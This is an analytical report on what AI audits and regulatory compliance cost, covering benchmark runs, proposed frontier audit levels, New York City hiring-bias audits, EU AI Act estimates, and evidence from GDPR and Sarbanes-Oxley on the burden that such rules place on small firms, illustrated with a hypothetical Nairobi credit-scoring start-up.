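These exact numbers may not hold in every case. The data on software engineering were so limited that they are consistent with no fall in price at all. The savings also varied with ability. On a set of difficult science questions, the price of the highest scores fell 31-fold a year, while the price of the lowest fell only 1.7-fold. A firm that uses a small, weak model may already pay so little that it can't save much more. Developers who move from old question-and-answer tests to agent tests may also lose the savings.

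Cottier (2025), in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, gives a wider range, with the price of a fixed level of ability falling 9- to 900-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues attribute their lower figures partly to measuring the cost of running a whole benchmark instead of the price per token, since newer models use more tokens. The cost of the whole benchmark seems the better measure for anyone paying for a test.

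Cottier estimates that testing new abilities thoroughly and promptly might cost millions of dollars a year, even though the same abilities soon become cheap to use. This is a good argument for having large companies or governments pay for the first tests, because a small developer that waits a year can test for the same ability much more cheaply.

### Four levels of audit for frontier developers

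Test scores are only part of an audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit of a frontier developer can give. A hypothetical example that shows how the levels differ is a laboratory that tests its public chatbot carefully but secretly lets its own engineers use a more capable, unfiltered version.

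An AAL-1 audit takes a few weeks to a few months. The auditors send questions to several versions of one system, switch off some of its filters, read a limited number of internal documents and interview key staff. They can find dangerous abilities that appear under standard tests, as well as basic failures in the safeguards. They would miss the engineers' version, because they examine only one system and largely accept what the company says about the rest. They could also miss abilities in the public chatbot that take unusual skill to bring out.

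At AAL-2, auditors spend months going through the company's records. They repeat some of its tests, examine logs and samples of training data, interview people in several departments, and check that the model they are testing is the one customers get. They can catch sloppiness, cherry-picked results and some gaps between policy and practice. They might come across the engineers' version in the records they sample, but a company determined to hide it probably could.

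AAL-3 auditors stay for years, with full access to every model and the authority to investigate anything. They monitor the company continuously and account for its use of chips, which would expose most concealment, including major secret training runs. But AAL-3 depends on the monitoring working and on at least one auditor being honest and competent. AAL-4 is for situations where even those assumptions are too risky, such as checking an agreement between the United States and China. Several independent teams would inspect sites without warning and test the chips for tampering. Evasion should then be possible only through entirely new methods or unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography.

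Brundage and colleagues "loosely estimate" that an AAL-1 audit could cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and AAL-3 or AAL-4 several million dollars a year. They describe the uncertainty as very high and don't break the figures down. Several of them work for organisations that test or audit AI, so they know the field but may also gain from bigger budgets. The figures for AAL-3 and AAL-4 are especially speculative because neither level was ready when Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026. They considered AAL-4 infeasible and AAL-3 very difficult, and thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 at best.

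The agent tests offer a rough check on the AAL-1 estimate. Running nine benchmarks eight times on nine models cost $320,000, or about $36,000 per model. That is 6% to 12% of the estimated fee. Tests for biological or cyber risks could cost more, but most of the fee would probably still pay for people's time.

These prices are for frontier developers, and the Nairobi firm isn't one. But Brundage and colleagues count a general-purpose model as frontier if it is no more than a year behind the best, and they recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI, so the recommendation could cover a fairly small laboratory. The lower estimate of $300,000 is 0.06% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million, and 6% for one that takes in $5 million.

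A small laboratory may get more for its money, though. An AAL-1 audit normally reveals little about a large developer as a whole, because the company has many other models and internal tools. If a laboratory makes only one system and does almost nothing else, the auditors will have seen most of its work. The harder problem is that the findings can become misleading within days or weeks if the developer changes the model or its filters, and a start-up still looking for customers will change both often.

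### Management certificates and the EU's estimate

An ISO/IEC 42001 audit should be much cheaper, since the certifier does not test any models. Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026), in *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, call the standard "a low bar" for that reason, though their foundation, Eticas, audits AI systems itself and so has a stake in the comparison. Certifiers usually quote separately for each client, so there is no standard price. If a certifier spent six days on the Nairobi firm at $1,200 a day, the first audit would cost $7,200 before travel. Certificates for management standards normally last three years, with a shorter check in each of the two years after the first audit. At two days each, those checks would bring the total to $12,000. The day counts and the rate are assumptions, but travel and local wages can make a large difference to a bill of this size.

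The European Commission has published an estimate for a related service, certifying an AI system under the EU AI Act. *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing* cites the estimate as €16,800 to €23,000 per system on average, or about 10% to 14% of the development cost. Those percentages imply a system that cost roughly €165,000 to build. The estimate comes from a 2021 study, three years before the EU adopted the final Act. The Nairobi firm could avoid this fee because providers of credit-scoring tools may do the check themselves.

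### New York City's hiring audits

New York City has the longest record with a law that requires a cheap, narrow audit. Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), employers and employment agencies must ensure that any automated hiring tool they use in the city has had a bias audit within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the audit and give the required notices.

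No official study of audit prices seems to exist. Langley (2026), in *How much does a NYC bias audit cost?*, reports that one seller, Bias Audit USA, has a list price of $1,950 for a single tool. He also says large firms often charge tens of thousands of dollars for complex jobs, but he writes for a company that competes with them.

The audit's main calculation is simple. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the tool advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the women's "impact ratio" is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, under a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. The auditor repeats the calculation for racial groups and for combinations of race and sex. Local Law 144 sets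 no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool.

A tool can also have a good ratio and still be unfair. Suppose a similar audit of a lender in Nairobi found that its credit tool approved 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women, a perfect ratio of 1.0. If 50 of the men and 80 of the women would have repaid their loans, the tool must have rejected at least 30 women who would have repaid, and possibly no such men. The auditor would need repayment data to discover this, and collecting and analyzing it would add to the cost of the audit.

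Missing data also make these ratios uncertain. Of the 116 bias audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected, 83% lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose another 50 people in the earlier example had applied without giving their sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them all, the women's selection rate would be 40 ÷ 150, or 0.27, and the ratio would fall to 0.53. If the tool advanced them all, the ratio would rise to 1.2. Using this method, Gerchick and colleagues found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They accept that the applicants with missing data are unlikely to belong to a single group. Under the assumption that those applicants resembled the others, the figure was 28%.

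When there are too few records of real applicants, the city allows auditors to use test data instead, and 16% of the audit reports relied on it. In some audits, a computer generated the applicants' scores at random. Random scores will tend to be similar for every group, however the tool behaves in practice.

Small employers are especially likely to have too little data. If 50 men and 50 women apply and the tool advances 25 men and 20 women, the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.8. If it advanced two fewer women, the ratio would fall to 0.72. Shea Brown, who runs the audit firm BABL AI, told the finance magazine CFO that smaller companies should push the work back onto the tool's vendor because they "won't have enough data to do a real audit". The vendor can pool records from many employers, which makes the statistics more reliable and should spread the cost. But the pooled results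 may not reflect any one employer's, since each can set its own cut-off score.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that the city's rules leave too many of these choices open, including how the auditor gets access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Two auditors could therefore charge very different prices for audits that meet the same legal requirement, and a small employer would have little reason to choose the more thorough one.

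The low price did not lead to many published audits. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students checked the websites of 391 employers a few months after the law took effect and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers weren't necessarily breaking the law, because it covers only tools that weigh heavily in a decision and lets employers judge whether theirs do. Some may not have used such a tool, and others may have feared that publishing a poor result would get them sued.

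Enforcement was weak as well. An employer can be fined up to $1,500 a day, so two days of fines could exceed Bias Audit USA's list price. But DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that New York's state comptroller concluded in December 2025 that the city's enforcement was "ineffective". The comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations where the city had found one, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). Cheaper audits may help small firms that already want or need one, but New York's experience suggests that price is often not what stops employers from publishing audits.

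### Prices side by side

The prices below come from different years and range from recorded spending to rough estimates. Most exclude the cost of the audited firm's own staff time.

| Product | Price | What the assessor examines | What the buyer learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortened question-and-answer benchmark | About $55–$109, for the most expensive model in HELM's 2022 accounts | A small sample of fixed questions | Roughly how the model ranks against others, but little about rare failures |
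| New York hiring-bias audit | $1,950 for one tool (one seller's list price) | Selection or scoring rates by sex and race | Whether the tool favours some groups, among applicants whose sex and race are known |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certification | Individual quotes; $7,200 for the first audit in the illustration above | Management procedures and records | Whether the firm manages its AI work as the standard requires, but not whether its product works well |
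| PaperBench, one run | About $9,500 | One agent's attempts to reproduce 20 papers | How well the agent does AI research on a single try |
| Certification under the EU AI Act | €16,800–€23,000 per system (2021 estimate) | One system, against the Act's requirements | Whether the system meets the legal requirements for sale |
| Nine agent benchmarks on nine models | About $40,000 once, or $320,000 with eight repeats | Agents' success at coding, web, science and customer-service tasks | How the agents compare and, with repeats, how dependable they are |
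| AAL-1 audit | $300,000–$600,000 (loose estimate) | One frontier system and some internal documents | Whether standard tests reveal dangerous abilities or obvious failures, if the company is honest |
| AAL-2 audit | $1 million or more (loose estimate) | One or more systems, plus records and staff across the company | Whether the company follows its own policies in the areas sampled |
| AAL-3 or AAL-4 audit | Several million dollars a year (loose estimate) | All the company's models, chips and decisions, continuously | Whether the company's safety claims are true, even if it tries to hide problems (most fully at AAL-4) |

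## What does compliance cost inside the firm, and why does it weigh more on small ones?

Outside auditors are often the smaller part of the cost of compliance. In the most quoted estimate for the EU AI Act's high-risk rules, they account for about a third of a firm's initial spending, and most of the rest goes to the firm's own work. A firm does much of that work once, however many products it sells, so a firm with one product pays nearly as much for it as a firm with twenty.

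### What the staff have to do

The Nairobi firm would have to do most of the following before it could sell its credit-scoring tool to a Spanish bank.

| Duty | Before the sale | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | List the ways the tool could harm applicants, and reduce each risk | Repeat as the tool or its use changes |
| Data records | Record where the old loan data came from, and check them for errors, gaps and bias | Repeat for new training data |
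| Technical documentation | Describe the design, training, tests and limits so that a regulator can check them | Keep it up to date |
| Logs | Build the tool so that it records its own operation | Store the logs |
| Instructions and human oversight | Explain the tool's accuracy to the bank, and let loan officers overrule a score | Revise the instructions |
| Accuracy and security | Measure errors and test resistance to tampering | Retest new versions |
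| Quality management system | Write down who does each of these jobs, how, and who checks | Make sure that staff follow it |
| Conformity assessment | Confirm that the tool meets the rules, sign a declaration and register the tool | Repeat after a substantial change |
| Monitoring after sale | Plan how to collect results from the bank | Collect them, fix faults and report serious incidents |

A careful firm already does some of this. It probably measures its error rates, for example, but may not keep the results in a form that a regulator could follow. The work is also ongoing. *The AI Act*, a 2022 paper from the consultancy Intellera by Pellegrino, Mancini and colleagues, examined seven requirements in the draft law and found recurring costs in all of them, but one-off costs in only three.

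### Where the €193,000 to €330,000 comes from

Nearly every figure in this debate goes back to *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021), which the Brussels think tank CEPS led for the European Commission. The study gives two main estimates of the cost of the work firms must do themselves, and later writers often confuse them.

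One estimate of compliance costs is for a single AI system that cost €170,000 to build. It includes 343 hours of staff time at €32 an hour (€10,977), €500 for extra data, €5,000 for security testing and a fifth of one employee's time for a year (€12,800). The total is €29,277, or 17% of the development cost.

The other is for a whole company and rests largely on one person's experience. Koen Cobbaert, a health software specialist at Philips, described a firm with 100 employees bringing one medical device to the EU market. At a workshop, six of the eleven survey respondents thought his numbers were the most realistic. For smaller firms, Renda and colleagues assumed that, for most cost items, half the cost is fixed and half rises with the number of staff. The last column below applies their formula to a firm of twelve.

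| Item | 100 employees | 12 employees |
|---|---|---|
| Designing the quality management system | €80,100–160,100 | €44,900–89,700 |
| Training staff and writing up the system | €4,800 | €2,000 |
| Outside audit of the system | €32,550–65,100 | €18,200–36,500 |
| Information security system | €30,000 | €16,800 |
| Outside audit of information security | €32,550 | €18,200 |
| Documents for one product | €10,000–30,000 | €5,600–16,800 |
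| Outside review of those documents | €3,000–7,500 | €1,700–4,200 |
| **Total to get started** | **€193,000–330,050** | **€107,400–184,100** |
| Each year: one full-time employee and an outside audit | €71,400 | €71,400 |

Designing a quality management system makes up less than half of the total that people usually quote as its price. The twelve-person firm pays less overall but nearly five times as much per employee.

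The Nairobi firm is allowed to check its own tool, so it could skip the outside audits and review, which would lower its starting cost to between €69,000 and €125,000. Its yearly figure also looks too high, because the formula includes one full-time compliance employee whether a firm has twelve people or a hundred. But the estimate excludes legal advice and sales lost while waiting for approval, and both could be large.

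Renda and colleagues finished their study in April 2021, the month the Commission published its first draft of the Act. They estimated the cost of five requirements from an earlier policy paper, and a risk management system was not among them.

### The €31 billion dispute

Three months later, Mueller's *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (2021) estimated that the act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and predicted that AI investment would fall by almost 20%. Mueller worked for the Center for Data Innovation, an American think tank. He took his numbers from the CEPS study, and CEPS objected to how he had used them.

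CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) explains that the 17% overhead applies only to high-risk systems, which the study took to be 10% of the total. Mueller seemed to have applied it to all AI investment. The paper adds that even high-risk systems incur the full 17% only if the firm meets none of the requirements already. On €100 million of AI investment, the overhead would be €17 million by Mueller's method and €1.7 million if a tenth of the systems are high-risk. It falls to about €1.1 million after the 36% that Renda and colleagues deducted for existing good practice and learning over time.

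CEPS was right about this. The study's upper estimates for 2021 to 2025 total €31.3 billion if every AI system is covered and no allowance is made for existing practice. If 10% of systems are covered and the allowance is included, they total €2.4 billion, or €4.4 billion with conformity assessments.

Mueller's estimate of the cost to a single firm was better. His press release, *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, said that a typical small or mid-sized enterprise deploying a high-risk system would face costs of up to €400,000. CEPS replied that he had probably added €330,000 and €71,400, and that only a high-risk provider with no quality management system would pay the full amount. But Renda and colleagues had done the same addition, and gave €401,450 as the top of their range for the first year. Mueller's figure is therefore theirs, but he was wrong to apply it to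 a typical enterprise and to one that only deploys a system. The savings cooperative that buys the Nairobi firm's tool, for example, would not need a quality management system.

The overall cost depends heavily on how many firms already have such a system. ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021) reports that Commission staff left its cost out of their official impact assessment because, they said, most companies making AI already had one and counting it would be "misleading". Renda and colleagues thought small firms were less likely to have one, so CEPS's reply is stronger for the economy as a whole than for start-ups. Even for a 100-person firm with an existing system, the study puts the starting cost at €117,750 to €174,800, mostly for audits and information security.

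The 10% assumption may also be too low for start-ups. The appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?* used a language model and legal reviewers to try to classify 628 German AI start-ups, and reached a conclusion on 559. Of these, 25.4% had at least one high-risk use. The Commission had expected 5% to 15%, but that was a share of applications, whereas the institute counted each start-up by its riskiest application, so the two figures don't measure quite the same thing.

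### Later estimates

Pellegrino and colleagues modelled a larger firm, with 150 employees and €23.2 million in revenue, and got four answers:

- About €4 million, if all the firm's revenue is treated as spending on AI systems that each carry the 2021 cost.
- €611,000, if only its research and development spending is treated that way.
- €301,200, from adding up software subscriptions (€146,400), staff work at 4% of research spending (€138,000) and one conformity assessment (€16,800).
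- €229,444, if publicly funded innovation hubs take over some of the work.

They prefer the third method, which comes to 1.3% of revenue and seems the most sensible of the four. But it leaves out set-up costs and risk management, and nearly half of its "subscriptions" figure is the €71,400 from the 2021 study, which covered an employee and an auditor, not software.

For a 2025 study by the German AI Association and the General Catalyst Institute, a venture capital firm's policy arm, Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025) interviewed 23 AI providers about the technical standards that will spell out the Act's requirements. OECD's *Making digital regulation work* summarises the result as a yearly cost that starts at about €200,000 for small and mid-sized firms and covers buying, interpreting and applying the standards. This was a forecast, because European standards bodies had not finished most of the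 standards. The association wants lighter rules, but Kilian, who sits on its board, also runs CertifAI, an AI testing company that gains when firms have to buy tests.

In March 2026, *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* (Bonefeld-Dahl, 2026) put the cost for a 50-person company higher, at €320,000 to €600,000 initially plus up to €150,000 a year. Bonefeld-Dahl heads DIGITALEUROPE, an industry lobby. Her lower figure comes from the 2021 study, whose top estimate for a firm of that size was €319,000, including a year of running costs. For her upper figure, she cites the German study for €300,000 in annual operating costs, over €200,000 for certification and €100,000 for personnel. These add up to €600,000, but certification and personnel together already equal the operating costs, so she may have counted the same money twice. Her headline and her warning of a 20% fall in AI investment match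 Mueller's claims from five years earlier.

The European Commission estimates in its *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) that the amendments it proposed in November 2025 would save €297 million to €433 million a year, but little of that has to do with small high-risk providers. At least half comes from no longer requiring every company that uses AI to train its staff about it. The Commission calculated this saving by multiplying 222,750 companies by an assumed €1,000 each. Simpler paperwork for companies just above the EU's size limit for small and mid-sized firms would save them about €2,000 per system, a quarter of an €8,000 cost taken from the 2021 impact assessment.

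The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus* (2025) gives a much larger figure, €5 billion by 2029, as the saving from a package of digital reforms covering AI, data protection, cookies and the reporting of cyber incidents. The German AI Association (2026) cites this figure as a measure of how heavy the AI Act's burden is, but it includes savings from the other reforms too.

### What have firms actually spent?

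Nobody seems to have measured what small firms spend complying with the EU's high-risk rules, and good data may be years away because the EU has delayed those rules until December 2027. The Commission surveyed companies that had promised to comply early with parts of the Act and got 44 responses, nearly half of them from companies with more than 750 employees. Its staff concede that evidence on costs is limited.

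The following anecdotes come from organisations campaigning for changes to the law, and none includes a sum of money. The German AI Association quotes a mid-sized industrial AI company that spent "enormous resources in personnel and external consultancy" without improving its product, and a small legal technology firm that faced about a thousand pages of rules. Bonefeld-Dahl describes a manufacturer whose production kept stopping at night because animals set off its safety barriers. It developed an AI camera that could tell animals from people, but gave up the project after looking at what the Act would require.

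The closest we have to real accounts are surveys of spending on the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Renda and colleagues collected several, and their results vary widely. A Dublin survey found that nine in ten small and mid-sized firms spent about €5,000 on preparation, while one by the privacy software company DataGrail found that 74% of small and mid-sized firms spent more than $100,000. In a 2019 survey of small businesses, 51% had spent between €1,000 and €50,000, and 18% had spent more. Since estimates for a law already in force can differ by a factor of twenty, a forecast of €200,000 for the AI Act should have wide error bars.

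Uncertainty about the rules may be a problem for small firms before money is. When the Commission asked a panel of them what made the AI Act difficult, 30% said they were unsure what it covered and which rules applied, and 12% mentioned a lack of resources. But finding out which rules apply also takes resources, even for a firm that turns out to be exempt.

### Why the same bill weighs more on a small firm

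A simple formula gives the share of revenue that a firm spends on compliance:

burden = (F + vn) / R

F is the fixed cost of getting started, v is the cost per system, n is the number of systems and R is the firm's yearly revenue.

At the 2021 range of €193,000 to €330,000 for F, set-up alone would cost a firm with €2 million in revenue between 9.7% and 16.5% of that revenue. For a firm with €150 million, it would be 0.13% to 0.22%. The small firm's share is 75 times as large because it faces the same set-up cost with 1/75 of the revenue.

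The gap narrows once the cost of each system is included, because large firms usually have more systems. Suppose the small firm has one high-risk system, the large firm has twenty, and each costs the €29,277 from the 2021 study. The burden is then 11.1% to 18.0% for the small firm and 0.52% to 0.61% for the large one, or 21 to 29 times as high for the small firm.

Using the same F for both firms overstates the small one's relative burden, because it has fewer people to train and fewer procedures to write. If a twelve-person firm that checks its own compliance pays the lower estimate of €69,000 to €125,000, and the large company pays five times the 2021 figure, set-up costs the small firm 3.5% to 6.3% of its revenue and the large one 0.64% to 1.1%. The small firm's share is still more than five times as large, even under assumptions chosen to favour it.

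Measuring the cost as a share of revenue can also understate the problem. If the small firm keeps 10% of its revenue as profit, a cost of 5% takes half the year's profit. A start-up with no sales yet has to pay from its investors' money. If it has €1 million in the bank, it must spend an eighth of that, €125,000, before learning whether anyone wants the product. In a firm of twelve, the person who writes the technical documentation is probably also helping to build the tool, so compliance also delays the product.

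Renda and colleagues warn against overstating the burden on small firms. Small firms' products may be simpler to document, and competition among advisers and auditors should eventually push prices down. They expect the difference in compliance costs between small and large firms, as a share of investment, to become very small in the long run. That may be true of fees, but competition won't do much to reduce the hours a firm's own staff need to understand the rules.

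### When revenue is local and the bills are in dollars

A firm in a poorer country pays its staff less, which should reduce the cost of compliance, since staff do most of the work. But the firm usually charges its customers less too, and foreign auditors and cloud computing companies don't lower their prices to match.

Suppose a European firm with €2 million in revenue needs outside audits and spends €193,000 on getting started, the low end of the 2021 range. About €125,000 of that is its own work and €68,000 goes to outsiders. A similar firm in Kenya has the same number of customers and staff, but its prices and wages are a quarter of the European level. (The quarter is an assumption, and the example treats euros and dollars alike.)

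- Its revenue is €500,000.
- Its own work costs about €31,000.
- The outside bills are still €68,000, because the auditors charge international rates.
- The total is about €99,000, which is 19.9% of revenue.

The Kenyan firm spends half as much as the European one, but its burden is twice as large (19.9% against 9.7%). If every cost had fallen to a quarter of the European level, the burden would have stayed at 9.7%. In general, if L is the local part of the cost at European prices, D is the part priced in dollars, and R is the European firm's revenue, the Kenyan firm's burden is (L + 4D) / R, so each euro of dollar-priced costs adds four times as much to the burden as it would in Europe.

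Exchange rates add a risk that the European firm doesn't have. If the Kenyan shilling lost 20% of its value against the dollar, the foreign bills would rise by 25% in shillings and the burden would reach 23.3%. The firm would also pay more for the cloud computing it uses every day. If nobody in Nairobi knew EU law well enough to write the documentation, the firm would have to hire a foreign consultant, which would move part of the work from L to D.

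The result reverses for a firm that sells mainly to Europe. If the Kenyan firm earned €2 million from European banks and paid Kenyan wages, the same €99,000 would be 5.0% of its revenue, about half the European firm's burden. EU-style rules are therefore hardest on a firm that serves mostly local customers. Such a firm may face them because it is seeking its first small contract in Spain or because its own government has copied them.

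## Have compliance costs driven out small firms in other fields?

New rules in other fields have pushed small firms out of particular markets, but there is much less evidence that the rules made firms close. More often a firm dropped a product, never launched one, raised less money or found a new owner. The EU's rules for high-risk AI don't apply until December 2027, so nobody can yet count the AI firms that gave up because of them. Rules on data protection, company accounts and food exports have been in force longer, and researchers in all three fields have tried to estimate what would have happened without them.

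### Did the GDPR kill a third of all apps?

The GDPR, which took effect on May 25, 2018, limits what firms can do with personal data. Fines can reach 4% of a firm's worldwide revenue or €20 million, whichever is larger. Apps are useful for studying its effect on small developers because one person can make an app.

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) covers 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. About 100,000 apps had been disappearing each quarter, but 600,000 disappeared in the second quarter of 2018. By the end of that year, the store had about a third fewer apps than at its peak. The apps that left around that time accounted for only about 3.3% of total usage.

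Janßen and colleagues worry more about the apps that were never launched. A developer knows what an existing app earns and will drop it only if it isn't worth fixing. But developers can't tell which new apps will succeed, so a higher cost of launching prevents some successful apps as well as failures. New launches fell by 47.2% after the GDPR, and launches of apps that went on to reach 100,000 installations fell by 40.0%. If developers could predict which apps would succeed, the second figure would have been close to zero. The researchers estimate that users would eventually lose 32% of the benefit they get from apps. Their model removes apps at random, so this estimate may be somewhat too high if developers have even a little foresight.

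A response from the University of Oxford (2022) argues that Google removed many of the missing apps itself. Google had begun clearing out old, copied and low-quality apps, and the Play Store lost 116,654 apps in one day in March, almost two months before the GDPR took effect. Apple's store, which had always removed outdated apps, had no similar drop. Google can remove apps on this scale without a new law. Harris (2025), in *The Great App Purge Googles Quality Overhaul*, reports that a later clean-up cut the Play Store by 47%.

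One of the Google rules that the Oxford response blames required apps to support newer versions of Android, but a source it cites for that rule dates it to late 2018, after most of the apps had gone. Janßen and colleagues also found that 29.7% of apps asking for sensitive permissions left within one quarter, compared with 15.6% of the others. The difference may reflect the GDPR, but it may also reflect Google's removal of apps that collected sensitive data without a privacy policy.

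Comparing countries doesn't show whether the GDPR caused apps to disappear. In the year after it took effect, 42.1% of apps from EU developers disappeared. For developers in six countries outside the EU, including India, Israel and Japan, the share ranged from 37.7% to 50%. The GDPR covers any app with EU users, so it might have caused the losses both inside and outside the EU, but something else might have caused them.

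The fall in launches is better evidence than the exits, because launches also roughly halved in Apple's store, which Google's clean-up can't explain. Janßen and colleagues also surveyed 650 German app developers in October 2019. One in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. The survey could reach only developers still in business, so it may understate the damage.

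Compliance work was only part of the problem, however. Among developers who earned money from advertising, 38% said their revenue had fallen, since the GDPR also made it harder to target ads. The study also counts apps rather than firms, and a developer can withdraw one app and stay in business.

### What investors and customers did

A start-up can also fail before it has a product because investors lose interest. In *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment*, Jia, Jin and Wagman (2018) looked for this effect by comparing venture deals in the EU and elsewhere, in which investors buy shares in young companies. The final version covers January 2014 to April 2019. According to INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021), the number of monthly deals in the EU fell by 26.1% relative to the United States. The relative fall was 30.3%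 for companies up to three years old and about 31% for companies that relied heavily on data.

The fall in European deals is measured relative to the United States, so an American boom could look like damage from the GDPR. If the EU and the United States each started with 100 deals a month, and American deals rose to 125 while European deals stayed the same, that would count as a 20% fall in Europe.

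*How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025) addresses much of this problem by comparing industries that depend heavily on data with industries that don't, on both sides of the Atlantic. A general boom in America or slump in Europe should affect both kinds of industry, so it should not explain a difference between them. The study still finds a relative fall of 19.2%, but for a narrower group of deals, those with American investors and no EU investors. Two of the researchers also worked on the earlier study, so this is not fully independent confirmation. The result does suggest that foreign investors are quick to pull back from a market with new rules, which would be a problem for a start-up in Nairobi or Dhaka that has few local investors.

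Customers reacted even faster. In *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) studied the outside vendors that websites use for advertising, hosting, visitor statistics and social media buttons. They repeatedly visited more than 27,000 popular websites during 2018, each time appearing to be a user in France, and recorded which vendors each site contacted.

One week after the GDPR took effect, the sites' use of vendors had fallen by 15%, and three-quarters of that drop came within two days of the deadline. This timing strongly suggests that the GDPR caused the drop. Sites were more likely to keep the biggest vendors, so market concentration (how far a few firms dominate) rose by 17%, with Google and Facebook gaining the most share. The small vendors may have complied with the law and still lost business, because websites worried about fines may have trusted well-known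 companies more or wanted to keep the better product.

Both changes had disappeared by the end of 2018, except in advertising, where sites still used 6% fewer vendors and concentration was 6.3% higher. Websites had been adding vendors for over a decade, so even a return to the old level could leave small vendors with less business than they would otherwise have had. Regulators also issued no fines in this industry until the end of 2020, and websites may have gone back to their old habits once they noticed the lack of fines.

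Sites with a small share of EU users cut more vendors than sites with a large share. Johnson and colleagues suspect this is because fines depend on worldwide revenue, so a site with few European visitors risked a large fine to serve them. A software exporter in the Global South with one or two European customers would be in a similar position and might give them up.

### Sarbanes-Oxley and the $75 million line

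The closest match to an AI audit rule is probably section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Section 404 requires a public company's managers to assess the procedures that keep its accounts accurate. An outside auditor must then test those procedures and give an opinion on them, called an attestation. Like certification to ISO/IEC 42001, this process mainly checks how a company works.

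Larger companies have needed the attestation since 2004. The regulator repeatedly postponed it for companies with less than $75 million in publicly held shares, and Congress permanently exempted them in 2010, according to *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), a report from GAO, the congressional watchdog.

The delays created a natural experiment. A company with $74 million in public shares is much like one with $76 million, but only the second had to comply with section 404. Iliev (2010), in *The Effect of SOX Section 404*, used this cutoff to separate the effect of section 404 from everything else affecting small companies. He found that companies that had to comply reported their earnings more cautiously, as Congress had hoped. But complying also imposed real costs and on balance reduced the market value of small firms, which suggests investors thought the better accounts were worth less than they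 cost.

*SOX Section 404 and Corporate Innovation* (Gao and Zhang, 2019) used the same cutoff and found that companies subject to section 404 produced fewer patents, especially if they were already short of money.

The weakness of this method is that companies could choose which side of the $75 million line they were on. Some deliberately stayed below it by investing less, paying more cash to shareholders and even releasing more bad news. Companies just below the line may therefore be an imperfect comparison for those just above it. This is also a drawback of the exemption itself, since it gave companies that would otherwise have grown a reason not to.

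Kamar, Karaca-Mandic and Talley, in *Going-Private Decisions and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002*, examined whether public companies that were taken over went to private buyers, which took them off the stock market, or to other public companies. They compared American companies with foreign ones that the act didn't cover. The results suggest that the act pushed small American firms out of the public market in the year after it passed, with little effect on larger ones. But no one needed a section 404 attestation yet, so these firms left because of other parts of the act or because of requirements they expected later. They stayed in business under private owners, with fewer disclosure rules.

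Sarbanes-Oxley audit fees were modest compared with the estimated costs of AI compliance. RAND's *Do Benefits of Sarbanes-Oxley Justify the Costs?* reports that among companies worth less than $75 million, median audit fees in 2004 were 1.14% of revenue for those that filed reports on their internal controls and 0.79% for those that didn't. On revenue of $20 million, the difference would be $70,000. Preparing for the EU AI Act could cost a firm with €2 million in revenue at least 3.5% of that revenue, even if the firm checks its own compliance. The RAND figures leave out staff time, so the real gap between the two laws' costs is smaller than the difference between these percentages.

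More recent figures come from companies that outgrew the exemption. GAO found that audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%, in the year a company first needed the attestation, and by much less the year after. Its sample of 98 companies is too small to represent all companies that outgrew the exemption. One biotechnology company expected its audit fees to double to $1 million, with another $400,000 in internal costs.

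Coates and Srinivasan (2014), in *SOX after Ten Years*, reviewed 120 papers and concluded that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act had burdened smaller companies disproportionately, but that costs had fallen over time as regulators changed how they applied it. In 2007, for example, the board that oversees auditors dropped procedures it considered unnecessary.

Some of the cost of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act fell on organisations it didn't cover. Public companies suddenly needed far more of their auditors' time, and there were too few auditors to meet the demand. Chicago Booth's *How Sarbanes-Oxley Led to Pricier Audits for Everyone* reports that increases in non-profits' audit fees more than doubled, and that private companies used audited accounts 12% less when borrowing from banks. More auditors later specialised in non-profits, and within five years the concentration of the non-profit audit market had fallen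 by more than half.

### Was the exemption worth it?

Exempting small companies saved them money, and one study that GAO reviewed found that lower compliance costs let companies invest more in research. The harm to investors is less clear. From 2014 to 2016, an average of 2.5% of small exempt companies had to make a major correction to their accounts each year, compared with 2.7% of the mid-sized companies that needed an attestation. The rate was 4.0% for young companies with a separate exemption, but they might make more mistakes anyway.

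Attestations also miss many problems. GAO cites a study of companies whose accounts later turned out to be wrong. Auditors had already warned of weak procedures in only 34% of cases and had given a favourable opinion in the other 66%.

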